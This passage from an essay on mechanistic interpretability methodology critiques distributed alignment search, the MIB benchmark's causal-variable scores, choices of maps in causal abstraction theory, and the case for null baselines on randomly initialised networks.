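Another result in the same paper is much better evidence. IIA for the input month fell by about 80 points from just before the layer 18 MLP to just after it, although the search and its number of free parameters were the same at both sites. Eight directions are therefore not enough to force the right label at every site.

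The second result comes from swaps between tasks, using one subspace trained on plain addition and another trained on months, both swapped at once. Moving the state from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce February, and at layer 18 such swaps succeeded about as often as the model answers month questions correctly on its own. When the state moved from a month question into an addition question, over 60% of swaps made the model output the sum before its conversion to a month, or that sum plus 100, and none made it output a month. Neither subspace was trained on pairs that cross tasks, so a stored table of prompts can't explain these results. Copying the source's answer can't explain the swaps into addition either, because that answer was a month.

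### What the MIB benchmark rewards

The pronoun study cites the MIB benchmark's finding that DAS is the strongest method for locating causal variables, which bears on why researchers choose it. MIB has a public leaderboard and scores submissions on a private test set. In the track on causal variables, a submission consists of a map, a location in the network and the coordinates assigned to the variable. Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with trained masks over neurons, principal components and sparse autoencoder latents. They also swapped the full hidden state, the trivial alignment, and excluded examples that the model gets wrong without any intervention.

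The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers and then for the best layer.

| Variable | Model | DAS: mean | DAS: best | Full state: mean | Full state: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, science questions | Gemma-2 2B | 88 | 94 | 63 | 100 |
| Position of the answer, science questions | Gemma-2 2B | 76 | 88 | 43 | 74 |
| Position of the answer, simple questions | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 78 | 100 | 49 | 99 |
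| Carry in two-digit addition | Gemma-2 2B | 31 | 35 | 29 | 35 |
| Carry in two-digit addition | Llama-3.1 8B | 54 | 65 | 35 | 45 |

For the answer letter, the counterfactual label is the source's own answer, so copying the full state reaches 100% in the best layer, against 94% for DAS. Reported alone, the DAS score would look impressive but would not be evidence of separate variables. The position of the answer is a better test. When the source has both a different position and different letters, the label is the base's letter at the source's position, which copying the full state should get wrong. Even so, the full state scored 99% for Qwen in its best layer, against 100% for DAS, so a claim about that layer would rest on a one-point difference.

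An alignment that does nothing should score about 25% on the carry, because half of the pairs use a random source, and in half of those the carry stays the same, so the answer shouldn't change. Gemma's 31% is close to that, and Mueller and colleagues describe it as chance. They see only faint signs of success for Llama, consistent with Dalton's failure to find a carry in Olmo-3.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the carry may be absent, or that the models may store it non-linearly, and they hope that more complex feature spaces will do better. Their definitions allow any invertible map, including a RevNet. The carry depends only on the two final digits, which have 100 combinations, and the dataset contains every one- and two-digit operand. A RevNet could therefore plausibly learn the carry from the digits and score well on the leaderboard without finding anything in the model. Running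 the same submission on a randomly initialised copy of the model would reveal this, but the benchmark scores only trained models.

DAS's first place is also less informative than it seems, because DAS is the only method in the comparison that learns its directions from the algorithm's labels. Mueller and colleagues call the result unsurprising and treat it as a ceiling for methods without that supervision. When Arora and colleagues subtracted a control score in CausalGym, DAS lost its lead to a linear probe on all but the smallest models.

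The benchmark's other track, which ranks methods for finding circuits, has stronger controls. Mueller and colleagues scored random circuits with three seeds and trained a small model to contain a known circuit. On that model, random circuits scored 0.44 at identifying the true connections, where 1 is perfect, and the best method scored 0.81. A similar model trained to contain a known causal variable would suit the track on causal variables too.

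### Four views of what to require

Sutter and colleagues believe that researchers must decide case by case which maps to use, so they don't propose a fixed standard. They suggest linear maps where there is reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant features linearly. Elsewhere, the researcher has to examine a trade-off between the map's accuracy and its complexity, and they know of no principled way to settle it. Their definitions do allow more exact claims. Because they define abstraction relative to a family of maps, a researcher can write "And-Or is a linear abstraction of this network" without making a claim about RevNet maps.

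The difficulty is with "reason to believe". DAS with a rotation assumes linear encoding, so the evidence for linearity has to come from elsewhere.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* contains the most detailed reporting proposal. It treats an explanation as a simple model that answers questions about the network, and defines its error as

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(\text{network}),\, e(q)\big)\big].$$

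Here *q* is a question such as "what does the network output after this swap?", μ is the distribution the experimenter draws questions from, *e*(*q*) is the explanation's answer, and *D* measures the mismatch. For DAS, μ is the scheme for sampling bases, sources and variables, and *D* is 0 if the outputs agree and 1 if they don't. IIA is then exactly 1 − L. The experimenter also has to choose which explanations to consider. For DAS, this means choosing the algorithms, the sites and the family of maps.

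Under this proposal, a paper would state all three choices and report the best explanation's remaining error. It would give the uncertainty over seeds, datasets and analysis choices, and test the result against explicit nulls, for example with the Monte Carlo test. If several explanations fit equally well, the paper would report all of them. It would also state whether its claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. Researchers need not write out the notation, but they should be able to name their choices when asked.

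Under the framework, researchers can still choose a short list of candidates that favours a preferred algorithm, but they must disclose the list so that readers treat it as an assumption and not as a finding. Removing questions never narrows the set of explanations that answer the remaining ones perfectly. In the equality task, for example, an experimenter who swaps only Y1 can't tell *both equality relations* from *left equality relation*.

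A month after the paper by Sutter and colleagues, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* separated the question of what it means for a system to implement an algorithm from the question of which translations between the two to allow. Geiger and colleagues answer the first by requiring that the algorithm be a causal abstraction of the system under some translation. They connect the second to the role of representation, and warn that looser constraints on translations may allow too many claims about what a system represents.

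One of their examples shows why the second question can't be skipped. In the terms of the equality task, imagine a system that stores two values: D1, whether the first two objects match, and D2, the final answer, computed in one step from all four objects. Now define a new quantity,

$$B_2 = [D_1 = D_2].$$

The final answer is True exactly when the two equalities agree, so B2 always matches the truth value of x3 = x4. The change of description is invertible because (D1, B2) contains the same information as (D1, D2). Under the new description, the system computes both equalities and then compares them. By the definition alone, a system that works out the answer in one step can therefore count as implementing *both equality relations*.

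A rotation would not allow this, because if True is 1 and False is −1, B2 is the product of D1 and D2, and no linear map computes a product. Restricting the maps therefore changes which algorithm the system counts as implementing, although the system stays the same.

*Causal Abstraction*, the longer treatment by Geiger and colleagues, presents the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, while Sutter and colleagues conclude that it isn't enough. These positions are closer than they sound, because a foundation can leave the choice of maps open, and Sutter and colleagues object to using the theory with no assumption about encoding. Two studies that Geiger co-authored, *Arithmetic in the Wild* and MIB, do make such an assumption, since both run DAS with orthogonal directions.

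Researchers could also use a theory of the subject matter to decide which maps to admit. Generative linguists face a similar problem, since many grammars can generate the same sentences, and they narrow the candidates with a theory of what human grammars can be like.

For arithmetic, interventions can already use features learned without counterfactual labels. Earlier research had found that language models represent numbers with sine and cosine features of periods such as 2, 5 and 10. *Arithmetic in the Wild* fitted linear probes for these features on plain addition, then used them to change the sum inside questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers moved towards the new sum. The probes had learned from numbers in a different task, so they had no opportunity to learn how to produce the right answers. But the features had to be scaled to ten times their natural size, and the paper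 acknowledges that these features alone may not fully override the later computation.

For a variable like word order in indirect object identification, no comparably specific theory exists. A general preference for simple explanations can partly make up for this, but it does not always favor one explanation over the others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a symmetry of the model swaps two equally minimal explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry can favor either one.

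### Objections to mandatory nulls

The *Dead Salmons* paper argues that many of the repairs to methods so far, such as probes with limited capacity and random baselines, are themselves statistical controls that researchers introduced one case at a time. This is its reply to researchers who may see false findings on random networks as faults of particular tools and expect better methods to remove the need for nulls. The carry problem in MIB gives a practical reason to keep nulls. If a new non-linear method scored 95% where DAS scores 65%, running it on an untrained copy of the network would be the obvious way to find out whether the method had improved or had merely become flexible enough to learn addition.

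Identifying the algorithm a network implements requires evidence that rules out other algorithms. This holds even if, as a realist might argue, the network implements one particular algorithm regardless of how it compares with random networks.

Exploratory work is a fairer exception, and the *Dead Salmons* proposal exempts studies that generate hypotheses. Swapping full hidden states to find a promising token position, as in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, needs no null. A search does need one when it also supplies the evidence for a claim. The pronoun study's layer search could be a good way to choose where to look, but "every mechanism is recoverable somewhere in the network" is a finding, so it needs a comparison with variables that the same search can't recover. In Eftekharizadeh's study, scrambled option letters reproduced most of a fitted direction's effect, which shows how such a comparison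 can change the conclusion.

The objection that these baselines take too much compute is strongest for DAS, because each null requires a new search. Even so, the added searches can be few compared with those a study already runs. For weekdays, *Arithmetic in the Wild* covers three variables, 32 layers, two sites per layer and eight intervention sizes, or 1,536 searches. Testing one variable at one fixed site and size on 20 random networks would add 20 searches, an increase of 1.3%. If the researcher chooses the site and size from the weekday results, each random network needs the full sweep, and the total rises by a factor of about 20.

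The pronoun study used about 150 hours on A100 GPUs for all its experiments, so repeating everything on one random copy of each model would at most double that. For models of 32 billion parameters and more, the researchers found a full DAS search over layers infeasible, so they chose layers by swapping whole hidden states on 200 examples. With that amount of compute, neither a DAS result nor a null distribution to test it against is feasible for models of that size.
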